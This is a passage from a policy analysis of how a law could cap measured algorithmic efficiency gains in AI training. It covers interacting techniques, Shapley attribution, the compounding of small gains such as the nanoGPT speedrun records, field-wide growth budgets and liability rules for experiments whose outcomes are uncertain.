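The band's width has to suit the actual baseline. If the baseline's exponent were 0.05 instead of 0.15, the same variation in loss would cause three times as much uncertainty in the gain (on a logarithmic scale), and three runs per arm could not reliably separate gains between about 1.37 and 1.64 from a threshold of 1.5. The law should fix the band in advance and require enough runs to make the measurement's uncertainty smaller than the band's width. If the band widened with the uncertainty of each test, an inventor facing a ban could get supervision instead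 by submitting a less precise test.

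## Techniques that yield a gain only in combination

A technique can have a gain of 1.00 in a careful test and still become valuable later, when somebody finds another technique to combine it with. Developers use dozens of techniques in one training recipe, so a law based on measured gain must specify who is responsible when two of them produce a gain only together.

### What counts as an interaction

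Suppose technique A has a compute-equivalent gain of *g*_A over the baseline recipe, technique B has a gain of *g*_B, and a recipe with both has a gain of *g*_AB. If neither affects the other, *g*_AB equals *g*_A × *g*_B. Otherwise the techniques *interact*, and the size of the interaction is

*I* = *g*_AB / (*g*_A × *g*_B)

An *I* above 1 means the techniques reinforce each other, and an *I* below 1 means they overlap, perhaps because they correct the same fault. In the nanoGPT experiments described earlier, the three separate gains on the smaller model multiplied to 3.65 and the combined gain was 3.48, so *I* was 0.95.

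An interaction that small can come from the choice of units alone. On the illustrative baseline, a change that lowers the loss by 0.09 nats has a gain of 1.51. Two such changes should have a combined gain of 2.28 if their gains multiply, but 2.34 if their reductions in loss add.

Even when a technique is tested alone, its measured gain depends on the rest of the training recipe. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the optimiser Adam makes transformers more efficient, yet most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) found that halving the number of attention heads in a small GPT-2 model changed which optimiser ranked best, though the ranking was based on a measure of how the network uses its capacity, not on loss.

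### Documented cases

The clearest cases pair a change that makes training less stable with another that restores stability. Raising the learning rate, for example, speeds up training until the rate is so high that the run breaks down. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) tested several learning rates with a new arrangement of normalisation, the step that keeps signals at a steady size. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) did the same with a gate that scales down parts of the attention output. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) added a penalty for uneven use of experts to a mixture-of-experts model. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (Cim, Arora and colleagues, 2026) combined training in 4-bit numbers with a Hadamard transform, which spreads out extreme values before the chip rounds them.

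| First change | Second change | Measure | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New normalisation | Learning rate doubled to 0.003 | Average benchmark score | 49.5 | 50.5 | 49.4 | 52.7 |
| Attention gate | Learning rate raised from 0.0053 to 0.008 | Perplexity (lower is better) | 7.363 | 7.101 | Training failed | 7.078 |
| Sparse experts | Balancing penalty | Perplexity (lower is better) | 45.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 35.6 |
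| 4-bit numbers | Hadamard transform | Extra training text needed | 0% | 26–27% | 0% | 8–9% |

In the last two rows, the "second only" figures follow from the design and needed no experiment. A network without sparse experts has no expert load to balance, and the Hadamard transform cancels out in the multiplication, so it matters only when rounding is coarse.

Doubling the learning rate to 0.006 did not improve Chen and Wei's standard network, but it added 2.2 points to the network with the new normalisation. At that rate, the new network averaged 55.5 and the standard one 52.3. A regulator who tested both at the lowest rate would have measured a difference of 1.0 point instead of 3.2. This kind of interaction is fairly easy to deal with, because the new normalisation only needs a different setting. If the official test tunes the learning rate separately for each network, the measured gain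 from the new normalisation will include the benefit of the higher rate.

The attention gate is a weaker case, since it produced nearly all of the gain by itself. Adding the gate changed the higher learning rate from ruinous to slightly helpful, with a gain of about 1.01 on the illustrative baseline. In a shorter set of runs with the gate, the higher rate made perplexity slightly worse, from 7.288 to 7.325, while the score on school mathematics rose from 32.4 to 36.6. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) reports that capping attention scores made no significant difference to perplexity by itself. Combined with a form of normalisation, it allowed a learning rate 1.5 times as high as normalisation alone did. However, the paper compared final perplexity at an ordinary learning rate, so it doesn't show that the extra stability leads to a better model.

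The balancing penalty is the best real example of a technique that has a gain of exactly 1.00 (no improvement) alone and a large gain in combination with another technique. Without the penalty, the sparse model's busiest expert handled 17.8 times the average load, and the model's loss was 0.12 nats lower than that of a comparable dense model. With the penalty, the loss was 0.23 nats lower, so the penalty accounts for almost half of the improvement.

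Splitting a network's layers into smaller parts, called experts, can even hurt on its own but help in combination with another technique. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) found, in over 2,000 training runs, that splitting the layers of an ordinary network made it worse at every size tested. But when the network activated only some of the parts for each token, the best parts were much smaller than an ordinary layer.

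The benefit of 4-bit training is speed. Each training step was 20% faster than with 8-bit numbers, and with the transform the whole run was 9–10% faster. Without the transform, processing the extra text would have taken more time than the faster steps saved. 4-bit training saves no operations with or without the transform, so the compute-equivalent gain stays below 1, and a rule based on that measure would allow the combination.

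Adding the same technique can also help in one laboratory's experiments and hurt in another's. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) reports that stochastic rounding, which rounds numbers up or down at random, closed the gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training. When Cim and colleagues used it with 4-bit numbers throughout, training failed to converge. The earlier experiments kept 16-bit numbers for part of the calculation, which may explain the difference. A regulator who tested only one of these versions could easily misjudge the combination.

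### How large interactions usually are

Dramatic cases are weak evidence of how often interactions matter. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to a small language model: sparse experts, the Muon optimiser, a less compute-intensive replacement for most attention layers, extra normalisation and an attention gate. Sengupta trained a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 possible on/off combinations, each with two seeds.

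The benefits were mostly additive. On average, the experts lowered the loss by 0.098 nats, Muon by 0.051, the attention replacement by 0.037 and the normalisation by 0.019. The strongest interactions changed a technique's benefit by about 0.024 nats, assuming that effects involving three or more techniques were negligible. On the illustrative baseline, 0.024 nats corresponds to a factor of 1.11. Interactions of that size would seldom decide a case under a threshold of 1.5, but would often matter under a threshold of 1.05.

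Some of the interactions were negative. The gate lowered the loss by 0.019 nats when Sengupta added it to the plain baseline, but made no clear difference on average across the selected combinations. Techniques for training on scarce data can also conflict. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), training on reversed text reached a loss of 3.910. Masking 15% of the tokens as well raised the loss to 3.963, apparently because it disrupted the reversed text.

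### Four ways to assign a gain of 1.30

Under a strict threshold of 1.05, techniques A and B both fall short alone, with gains of 1.00 and 1.02, but a recipe that uses both exceeds it with a gain of 1.30. The interaction is 1.30 / (1.00 × 1.02), or about 1.27. The table shows how much of the gain each method assigns to each technique.

| Method | A | B | Product | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
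| Each alone | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | Neither |
| Last one added, if A comes second | 1.27 | 1.02 | 1.30 | A |
| Last one added, if B comes second | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.30 | B |
| Removal from the full set | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.66 | Both |
| Shapley value | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.30 | Both |

When techniques yield a gain only in combination, testing each one alone misses nearly all of that gain. Attributing the gain to the last technique added accounts for all of it, but then whether a technique counts as restricted depends on the order in which the techniques were discovered.

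Machine learning papers usually measure a technique's contribution by ablation, which means removing it from the full recipe and measuring the loss in efficiency. Here, ablation counts the interaction twice because the recipe needs both parts to work. The two measured gains multiply to 1.66, although the full recipe is only 1.30 times as efficient as the baseline.

Gundlach and colleagues saw this in their ablations. When they replaced four components of a modern transformer one at a time, the product of the separate gains was 3.55, but replacing all four together gave a gain of 1.33, or 2.7 if they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. They suggest this is like putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, which would make the modern engine look like a bigger advance than it was.

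When techniques overlap, measuring each one's gain by removing it understates that gain. If two techniques each have a gain of 1.30 alone and also 1.30 together, removing either one from the pair changes nothing. Each would be assigned a gain of 1.00, and nobody would be responsible for the improvement.

#### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* is a compromise from game theory. Imagine adding the techniques to the baseline one by one, in every possible order, and noting by what factor the gain grows when each arrives. A technique's Shapley value is its average over all the orders. Because gains multiply, the average has to use logarithms, which makes it a geometric mean:

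- A multiplies the gain by 1.00 if it comes first and by 1.27 if it comes second. The geometric mean is 1.13.
- B multiplies the gain by 1.02 if it comes first and by 1.30 if it comes second. The geometric mean is 1.15.

The results always multiply to the combined gain, and a technique that never changes anything gets exactly 1.

Researchers already divide up AI progress this way. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) used Shapley values because its model was nonlinear and the coefficients didn't directly show each factor's contribution. It found that better algorithms had mattered about as much as more compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) attributed 60–95% of the gains to compute and the rest to algorithms. Both studies divided progress among a few broad factors, and a fitted formula could supply the result for each combination.

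A regulator dealing with new techniques has no such formula and would have to train the models. With *n* techniques there are 2ⁿ combinations: 32 for five techniques, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. If each run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes one month on 1,000 H100s, running every combination once on those GPUs would take almost three years for five techniques and 85 years for ten.

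Testing only a sample of the combinations takes fewer runs but leaves some effects indistinguishable. In Sengupta's selection of 16, the joint effect of the gate and Muon can't be separated from the joint effect of the other three changes. Repeating the runs made the measurements more precise but couldn't remove this ambiguity, which would be a serious problem in a legal dispute because the two explanations involve entirely different techniques.

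Each technique's Shapley value also shrinks as more techniques share the gain. If a gain of 1.30 depends on five techniques, all of them essential, each gets 1.054 and exceeds the threshold. With six, each gets 1.045 and all six are lawful, although together they undermine a compute cap just as much. The law would still need a limit on the combined gain.

### When a lawful component becomes significant

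Suppose A's inventor tests it honestly, finds a gain of 1.00 and publishes the technique. Two years later, someone else discovers B, and the two together yield a gain. No test of A at the time of publication could have revealed this, and most legal systems bar punishment for an act that was lawful when it was committed.

The wait can be much longer than two years. The original transformer of 2017 applied normalisation after each layer's output joined the main signal. Developers later moved the normalisation because deep networks trained poorly with it there. Chen and Wei moved it back in 2026 and made it work with two changes. They strengthened the connection that carries the signal past each layer, and they also normalised each layer's input. Their first version, with only the stronger connection, did worse than the standard design, so regulators who tested it would have had no reason to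 restrict it.

The law could respond to a significant combination in three main ways.

A rule could restrict only the combination, so developers could still use A or B, but not both. This places responsibility on people who knowingly use the pair and leaves other uses of each technique unrestricted. It would be difficult in practice because both papers are public, so anyone can try the pair on a small cluster. Developers would also have to know which pair is forbidden, and a public notice would reveal to everyone exactly what to try.

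A whitelist like the one in MIRI's draft wouldn't solve this if the draft's technical body approved techniques one at a time, because it could approve both A and B. The body would have to approve sets of techniques, and a list of 36 techniques contains 630 pairs and 7,140 groups of three.

*Restrict the last contributor.* If B is still unpublished, restricting it is the last chance to keep the combination from spreading. But an ordinary test could miss the combined gain. A gives no benefit alone, so nobody would have added it to the baseline recipe, and B would have a measured gain of 1.02. The regulator would find the gain of 1.30 only by testing B with techniques that had seemed useless. The rule is also arbitrary, because it would have restricted A if the two discoveries had come in the opposite order. Sometimes there is no last technique to restrict, because both are already published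 when a third researcher first combines them.

*Restricting all the components from then on* would avoid retroactive punishment and make the combination harder to rediscover, but it would cover far too much. The Hadamard transform rests on nineteenth-century mathematics with uses well outside AI. If it became part of a banned training method, the bans on teaching and publishing in the two later treaty drafts could extend to it. The rule would also have to exempt everything in the baseline, or the first successful addition to the transformer would make the transformer itself restricted research.

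The regulator should probably restrict the combination and any component that is still unpublished when it learns of the gain. If A is public, publishing B in effect publishes the pair, so B is worth withholding even though its own gain is 1.02. Withholding A by then would achieve very little. Inspectors could check large training runs for the pair without publishing a notice, but people with small clusters would then have no way to know that the pair was forbidden. They should be liable only if someone has told them or they have measured the gain themselves.

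### Testing with partners that nobody has seen

A law could require inventors to test each new technique with partners from an official list, such as sparse experts, low-precision arithmetic and recently published techniques. The list should include some techniques that showed no gain alone, because technique A was one of those. With 20 partners, each new technique would need 20 extra comparisons, each of which could produce a false alarm, and the tests would still miss gains that require three techniques together. Screening the pairs on small models would take less compute but would miss gains that appear only at larger scale.

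Inventors can't test their work with techniques that other companies keep secret. The regulator could run those tests if companies had deposited their recipes in confidence, as suggested earlier for the baseline. But an inventor who measured a gain of 1.00 and then received a ban would know that some secret method makes the technique valuable, and could start looking for it.

A regulator can't test a technique together with others that don't exist yet, so it can certify only that the technique's gain was below the threshold in combination with those known on a given date. It could retest old techniques whenever a promising new one appears, but with 100 old techniques on file, each new one would require 100 pair tests. A dated certificate should protect the inventor from punishment for the original publication, without giving anyone a permanent right to use the technique in new combinations.

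### What survives of premise 4

Premise 4 is that regulators can assign a gain to a particular piece of work. This is true of a complete recipe, because a regulator can compare one recipe with another however their parts interact. It is also roughly true of techniques whose gains nearly multiply, as most of Sengupta's did. It is not true of A and B. The figures of 1.00, 1.13 and 1.27 for A are correct answers to different questions, and further experiments can't show which one the law should use.

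A high threshold would make such disputes rarer, and part of the rule doesn't depend on premise 4. The yearly comparison of current practice with the original recipe would detect the gain of 1.30 once developers adopted the pair. The regulator could then lower the cap to match without assigning the gain to anyone.

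## Splitting work and adding up small gains

A threshold on each piece of work does not limit the total gain. Even if regulators measure every gain correctly, small lawful gains compound, and enough of them weaken a compute cap as much as one large gain that the law would have stopped.

### How fast small gains use up the headroom

Suppose the threshold is 1.05 and researchers find 20 methods a year, each with a gain of 1.04. All 20 are lawful. If everyone adopts them and their effects don't overlap, the combined gain over a year is 1.04²⁰, or about 2.2. At that rate, an assumed headroom of 100 would be used up in just under six years.

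In general, if researchers find *N* methods a year, each with a gain of *g*, a headroom of *H* lasts

*t* = log *H* / (*N* log *g*) years

The threshold affects this result only by capping *g*. With 20 gains a year of just under 1.05 each, the headroom lasts 4.7 years. With 200 gains a year of 1.01 each, it lasts 2.3 years, although each gain is far below the threshold.

These numbers of discoveries are not extravagant. Epoch AI's best guess for recent progress, 10× per year, is equivalent to about 59 gains of 1.04, or slightly more than one a week. Even a year's worth of published tweaks can look modest. Each model recipe that Patel and Han tested combined the publicly known improvements of its year, and the gain of 3.7 from 2019 to 2025 averages 1.24 a year. A threshold of 1.5 would have cleared a typical year's recipe as a whole, let alone any single tweak in it. (Their data gains averaged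 1.51 a year, almost exactly at that threshold.)

A regulator could try to work backwards from the headroom to a safe threshold. If the headroom has to last *Y* years, the highest acceptable threshold is

*T* = *H*^(1 / (*N* × *Y*))

The table gives this threshold for a headroom of 100.

| Lawful gains per year | To last 5 years | To last 10 years | To last 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
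| 20 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.009 | 1.005 | 1.002 |

Nobody knows *N* in advance, and the law doesn't control it. The thresholds in the bottom row are also too low to enforce. In the running example, with a standard deviation of 0.005 nats, detecting a gain of 1.005 would take more than 200 runs per arm.

It makes more sense to derive the threshold from the largest share of the headroom that a single discovery may use before regulators can react. If the headroom is *H* and that share is *s*, the threshold is *H*^*s*. With a headroom of 100, a share of 5% gives a threshold of 1.26 and a share of 10% gives 1.58. The threshold of 1.5 used in earlier examples corresponds to about 9%. The threshold should fall as the headroom shrinks. With a headroom of 10, the same 9% gives about 1.2. This threshold protects against sudden jumps, but a separate limit is needed for small gains that add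 up.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The *nanoGPT speedrun* is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and its history is a good record of how small gains accumulate. According to the project's description, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *modded-nanogpt*, entrants must use eight H100s to reach a loss of 3.28 or lower on FineWeb, a collection of web text. The speedrun's measure resembles the saving form of the compute-equivalent gain, with time in place of operations.

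Runs of the same code end with different losses, so an entrant must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target (*p* < 0.01). The organisers waive this requirement for changes that only make the code run faster. The starting time and the times for 2025 come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
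| Early 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes | 15 |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | 33 |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds | 35 |

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, for a total speed-up of 35 times. If every record had contributed equally, each would have been a speed-up of less than 1.05 times. But early changes, such as the introduction of the Muon optimiser, gave much larger speed-ups per record than later ones, so some of the early changes would have exceeded a threshold of 1.05.

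The May 2026 record is typical of recent ones. Three Yale students tried dozens of ideas that failed before they found an adjustable gate for the attention layers (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). The gate cut training by 30 steps and saved 0.6 seconds, a gain of about 1.007. Confirming a gain of that size in the running example would take over 100 runs per arm, which is feasible when a run takes 80 seconds but not when it takes a month.

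A 35-fold speed-up overstates the compute-equivalent gain. Some records came from 8-bit arithmetic and faster attention software, which save time but not operations. The significance rule also tests whether an entry meets the target, not whether its method beats the previous one. If the previous record reached 3.277 on average, the next entrant could stop a little earlier and still meet the target. But the rules forbid changes to the stream of training text, so the record leaves out gains from better data. Nobody knows how many of the techniques would help a large model.

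The supply of small gains may also stop depending on the number of researchers. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* used 19 of the records to test whether AI agents could reproduce the next improvement from the previous record's code, with or without hints. By June 2026, the developer Recursive SI had cut the actual record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, a gain of 1.03 times, through what Wang (2026) calls "AI-for-AI work". If agents can search for such gains around the clock, *N* could rise sharply while each gain stays lawful.

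### Deliberate splitting and honest small steps

The speedrun's contributors made small improvements because those were what they found. Someone who had found a large improvement could present it as several small ones to stay below the threshold. With a threshold of 1.05, they would have to split a method with a gain of 1.5 into nine parts, each with a gain of about 1.046. With a threshold of 1.5, five parts would be enough to hide a gain of 7.2, the estimate for the transformer.

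Some methods are easy to divide. A laboratory with a better data filter could release it for one category of web page at a time, and each release would provide part of the gain. Other methods work only as a whole, but their inventor could still publish the components separately and let readers assemble them.

Other areas of law have long dealt with people who divide an act to stay below a threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. They must add together the transactions they know one person makes in a single business day, so this rule depends on timing and identity. Federal law also makes it a crime to split transactions over any period to evade the report. A shopkeeper may deposit $6,000 twice a week because that is what the shop earns, but making the same deposits to avoid a report is a crime.

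European Union merger rules use a longer window and apply regardless of motive. They treat two or more deals between the same parties within two years as a single deal, dated to the last one.

In the United States, a large factory needs a special air-pollution permit for a change that raises its emissions significantly, for instance by 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Its owner might try to avoid the permit by describing one expansion as several minor projects. Regulators guard against this mainly by combining projects that are substantially related, technically or economically, under a policy that the Environmental Protection Agency adopted in 2009 and confirmed in 2018. Closeness in time is not enough by itself, and the agency presumes that projects three or more years apart are separate.

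The table shows how the three tests apply to research with gains of 1.04 when the threshold is 1.05. The timing test adds up everything one laboratory produces within two years.

| Case | Intent | Timing | Technical dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory splits one method into five papers, each building on the last | Combined, if someone can prove the purpose | Combined | Combined |
| A laboratory makes five unrelated improvements in a year | Separate | Combined | Separate |
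| Five laboratories each improve the previous one's optimiser | Separate | Separate | Combined |
| Twenty laboratories each make one unrelated improvement | Separate | Separate | Separate |

Intent is the fairest basis for punishment, but it is hard to prove. A bank customer's repeated deposits of $9,500 are evidence of intent. A series of gains just below 1.05 is weaker evidence, because random variation shifts a gain measured from a single pair of runs by about 3%. A training run with the complete method, dated before the laboratory published the first part, would be better evidence.

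The timing test doesn't require proof of motive, but it penalises large companies. A company with 20 independent teams would be responsible for a combined gain of 2.2, while the gains of 20 small companies with the same total output would not be combined. Large companies would then have a reason to move their teams into separate firms.

Technical dependence is the criterion closest to the law's purpose, but it needs a narrow definition. Nearly every paper on language models builds on the transformer, so a loose test would count almost the whole field as one project. Regulators could treat two pieces of work as one if the second can't function without the first, or if their combined gain is much larger than the product of their separate gains. Researchers could still avoid this test by deliberately splitting work into independent parts, so the law also needs the intent rule.

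None of the tests combines the gains in the last row. Twenty unrelated laboratories have not split up a single piece of work, and it would be unreasonable to hold any of them responsible for the others' results. However, their combined gain of 2.2 weakens the cap as much as a single method with that gain would.

### Limits on total growth

The direct remedy is a yearly *budget* of gain for the whole field. If a headroom of 100 has to last ten years, the budget is 100^(1/10), or a factor of about 1.58 a year. The regulator only has to compare current practice with the previous year's, without knowing how many discoveries contributed to the total or who made them.

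That comparison has to hold compute constant. Davidson shows why with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so it calculates a gain of about 3.3. But when it trains a model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, the result matches what the 2025 methods would have achieved with 2.5 × 10²⁵. The gain at fixed compute is therefore 2.5, and the first figure is higher because the new methods work better at larger scale. If the budget were 3, the field would have exceeded it by the first calculation but not by the second. Under a fixed cap on training compute, the two calculations converge because the largest lawful run is the same size every year.

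A budget also needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. If the regulator stopped approving methods once the year's budget was used up, researchers would race to get theirs approved first. This happened in Alaska's halibut fishery, which had a total quota but no individual shares until 1995. By the early 1990s, boats were racing to catch the fish in fishing periods of about a day.

Lowering the cap avoids the race. If the field's gain is 2.2 in a year with a budget of 1.58, the regulator would divide a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP by the excess, about 1.4, to get roughly 7 × 10²³. No one has to assign blame, but the lower cap restricts every developer, including those who made none of the gains. To cancel the gains entirely, the regulator would have to divide the cap by 2.2 every year. The cap would then reach 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's draft begins monitoring, in just under six years.

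#### Adjusting the share of compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes limiting how much compute frontier companies use to make models more capable. Each company would have to use at least, say, 70% of its compute for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Regulators would measure capability, perhaps with an index like Epoch AI's, and change the minimums if capability grew too fast.

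In the formula above, this policy lowers *N* instead of *g*. It would most slow work that needs large experiments. Barnett's survey found several innovations whose original experiments used negligible compute, so the number of discoveries might fall much less than compute. Safety research can also produce capability gains by accident. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that these equal another 5% of compute spent on capabilities, which doubles the effective share. It prefers publication to a ban on such gains because a regulator would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, and because a company has less reason to hide capability work in its safety share if competitors can read the results.

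This feedback lags because measured capability rises only after developers have found the methods and trained a model with them. Reducing the research share slows further discoveries but doesn't remove the methods companies already have.

#### Making compute the main source of growth

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the same group's scenario for an international agreement, the participating countries instead try to get most improvement from larger training runs and less from better methods. They reason that new methods spread easily and can't be recalled, so any secret project would soon have them, but it couldn't easily copy a huge stock of chips. For the same reason, they prefer advances that are hard to pass on, such as large collections of training environments or methods that need enormous compute.

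The aim of getting *most* improvement from compute limits the share that comes from other sources, but not the total. Under the scenario's plan, the largest runs grow by a factor of a million by 2035. If "most" means more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, better methods could contribute almost another factor of a million without breaking the rule. That may suit a plan for gradual, supervised growth, but it would not protect a fixed cap with a headroom of 100, under which all lawful improvement has to come from methods and data.

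The plan also makes research public, which spreads small gains to everyone. Its defenders expect openness to weaken the incentive to look for such gains, since a company couldn't keep the benefit to itself. But the speedrun's contributors publish everything and have kept finding improvements for two years, which is a reason to doubt this.

#### The SAFE AI Act

On 19 November 2026, US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The announcement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), emphasises safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The bill would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI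 bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer.

Such a limit would cover small gains from any source, including techniques that help only in combination. It would also cover growth from larger training runs, so without a compute cap it is much broader than a restriction on research. Transformer reports that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. At 20 gains a year, each by a factor of 1.04, the combined gain over those 18 months would be a factor of about 3.2.

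### What OpenAI's loss record shows about accumulation

Loss is another way to track the total. The OpenAI record that Pachocki published covers 13 *base models* (models before post-training). Loss was about 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

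On the illustrative baseline, a fall of 0.15 nats, like the one from GPT-4 to the mathematics model, is a gain of about 2. Twenty improvements of 1.036 each would multiply to that gain, and each would fall below a threshold of 1.05. The conversion from nats to gain is rough, for the reasons given earlier.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham place the start of the faster fall in February 2026, but the research behind it may be older. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the simplest explanation is a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have quickly followed it with several larger training runs. On this account, a regulator who tested each idea when researchers found it might have seen several modest gains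 in 2024 and 2025. When the ideas were all combined in one model, the regulator would have had nothing new to test, but the jump would have appeared immediately in the loss record.

gw offers this as the explanation to beat, not as established fact, and the published losses can't settle it. Larger runs, better data and better methods all lower the loss. Training OpenAI's current recipe with the compute of an older model, as in Davidson's correction, would help to separate them.

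Measuring loss also misses gains that accumulate after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit on loss would have restricted almost none of that progress.

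The size of this gap matters because OpenAI has proposed using loss for *common limits*. As Kaplan describes it, each company would commit not to cross a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress such limits would allow. He fitted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their base models' loss and their release dates. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this result transfers to the leading companies. If it does, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress, and the effect might be smaller because companies under a cap would put more effort into post-training.

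Progress can speed up on one measure of the total gain but not on another. OpenAI's pre-training loss broke from its earlier trend in 2026, but two capability indices did not. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output when answering. A budget based on either measure alone could therefore miss a year of rapid progress. The regulator should track pre-training loss and the scores of finished models separately, and tighten the cap when the gain on either exceeds its budget.

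## Rules for research whose effect is not known in advance

Researchers learn the size of a gain by training models and comparing them. Nobody can therefore be sure before an experiment whether a threshold on measured gain forbids it, and once the gain has been measured, the researchers already have the knowledge that the law is supposed to prevent. This makes Premise 5, that regulators learn of a gain early enough for a rule to work, doubtful even if everyone is honest and every measurement is exact.

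A researcher can't comply with the law by testing the method first, because the test is a comparison with the baseline recipe, and that comparison is the restricted research. A regulator who demands proof that a gain is below the threshold therefore requires an experiment that a strict reading of the law bans.

Often the only new information from an experiment is the measured result. The team had the idea and wrote the code beforehand, and other people may have had the same idea. But most proposed changes to the transformer do little or nothing, so knowing which ones work is valuable. If one idea in 50 works, publishing a single success spares the next developer about 50 experiments.

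### One surprising result under five rules

Suppose the remaining headroom is 10 and the threshold has therefore fallen to 1.2. A team at a mid-sized company makes a routine change to the order in which its models see their training text, and expects a gain of about 1.02. The team measures a gain of 1.4, which would use up about 15% of the headroom if everyone adopted the method.

| Legal structure | Before the experiment | After the team measures 1.4 |
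|---|---|---|
| Liability for the result, regardless of fault | Nobody can tell | In breach |
| Liability only if the team intended or knew of the gain | Lawful | Lawful so far, but in breach if the team keeps using the method or publishes it |
| Ban on gains that experts would have reasonably anticipated | Lawful if experts would have thought a gain above 1.2 highly unlikely | Lawful, but repeating the experiment is not |
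| Licence based on a forecast gain | Lawful with a licence | Lawful, unless the licence has a condition about surprises |
| Freedom to experiment, with a duty to stop, report and contain | Lawful | Lawful if the team does all three |

Liability regardless of fault is the simplest rule to state, but it deters far more work than necessary. Suppose a routine experiment is worth $20,000 to a company and has a 1% chance of producing a gain above 1.2, which carries a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $50,000, so the company cancels the experiment, even though it had a 99% chance of being harmless. If the company runs it anyway and the gain exceeds 1.2, the fine gives it a strong reason to hide the result.

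In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell compared making people pay for harm afterwards with regulating them beforehand. Liability works badly if the people responsible couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Regulation works badly if officials know much less about the risk than the people taking it. Both problems with liability apply to a leaked training method. No university team could pay for the collapse of a compute cap, and once a method has spread, it would be very hard to trace a dangerous model back to one experiment. Liability also loses some of its usual advantage, which is that private parties understand their own risks best, because the team didn't know the capability gain in advance either. Liability therefore can't be the main safeguard, though it can still support one.

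A rule based on intent would spare the team, but intent is a poor guide to results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models for ideas to improve small machine learning systems and for plausible ideas that would make them worse. Depending on the model, 15% to 27% of the ideas meant to do harm helped. One of these, a tenfold increase in a setting that keeps a dog-breed classifier simple, produced a sizeable improvement.

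A rule that depends on what researchers know about a method's effect also gives them a reason not to measure it. A team could train its new models on slightly different text from its old ones, so that the two could not be cleanly compared, and then adopt the method because it "seemed better". To prevent this, the law would have to treat deliberately avoiding a measurement as knowing the effect.

#### The "reasonably anticipated" standard

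This standard comes from American policy on risky pathogen research. A 2024 federal policy required extra review of research if scientists could reasonably anticipate that it would produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy defined an outcome as reasonably anticipated if experts in the field would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. They didn't have to be confident, but an outcome they considered possible but highly unlikely did not count.

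The government soon rescinded that policy (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025). The White House approved a replacement on 20 July 2026, and Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) covered infectious disease experts' concerns about it. According to the NIH notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the new policy denies federal support to research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of a list of dangerous outcomes and could also seriously harm society. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move away from a limited list of pathogens towards the potential consequences of research. American policy now defines restricted biology research more by its effect and less by its topic than before.

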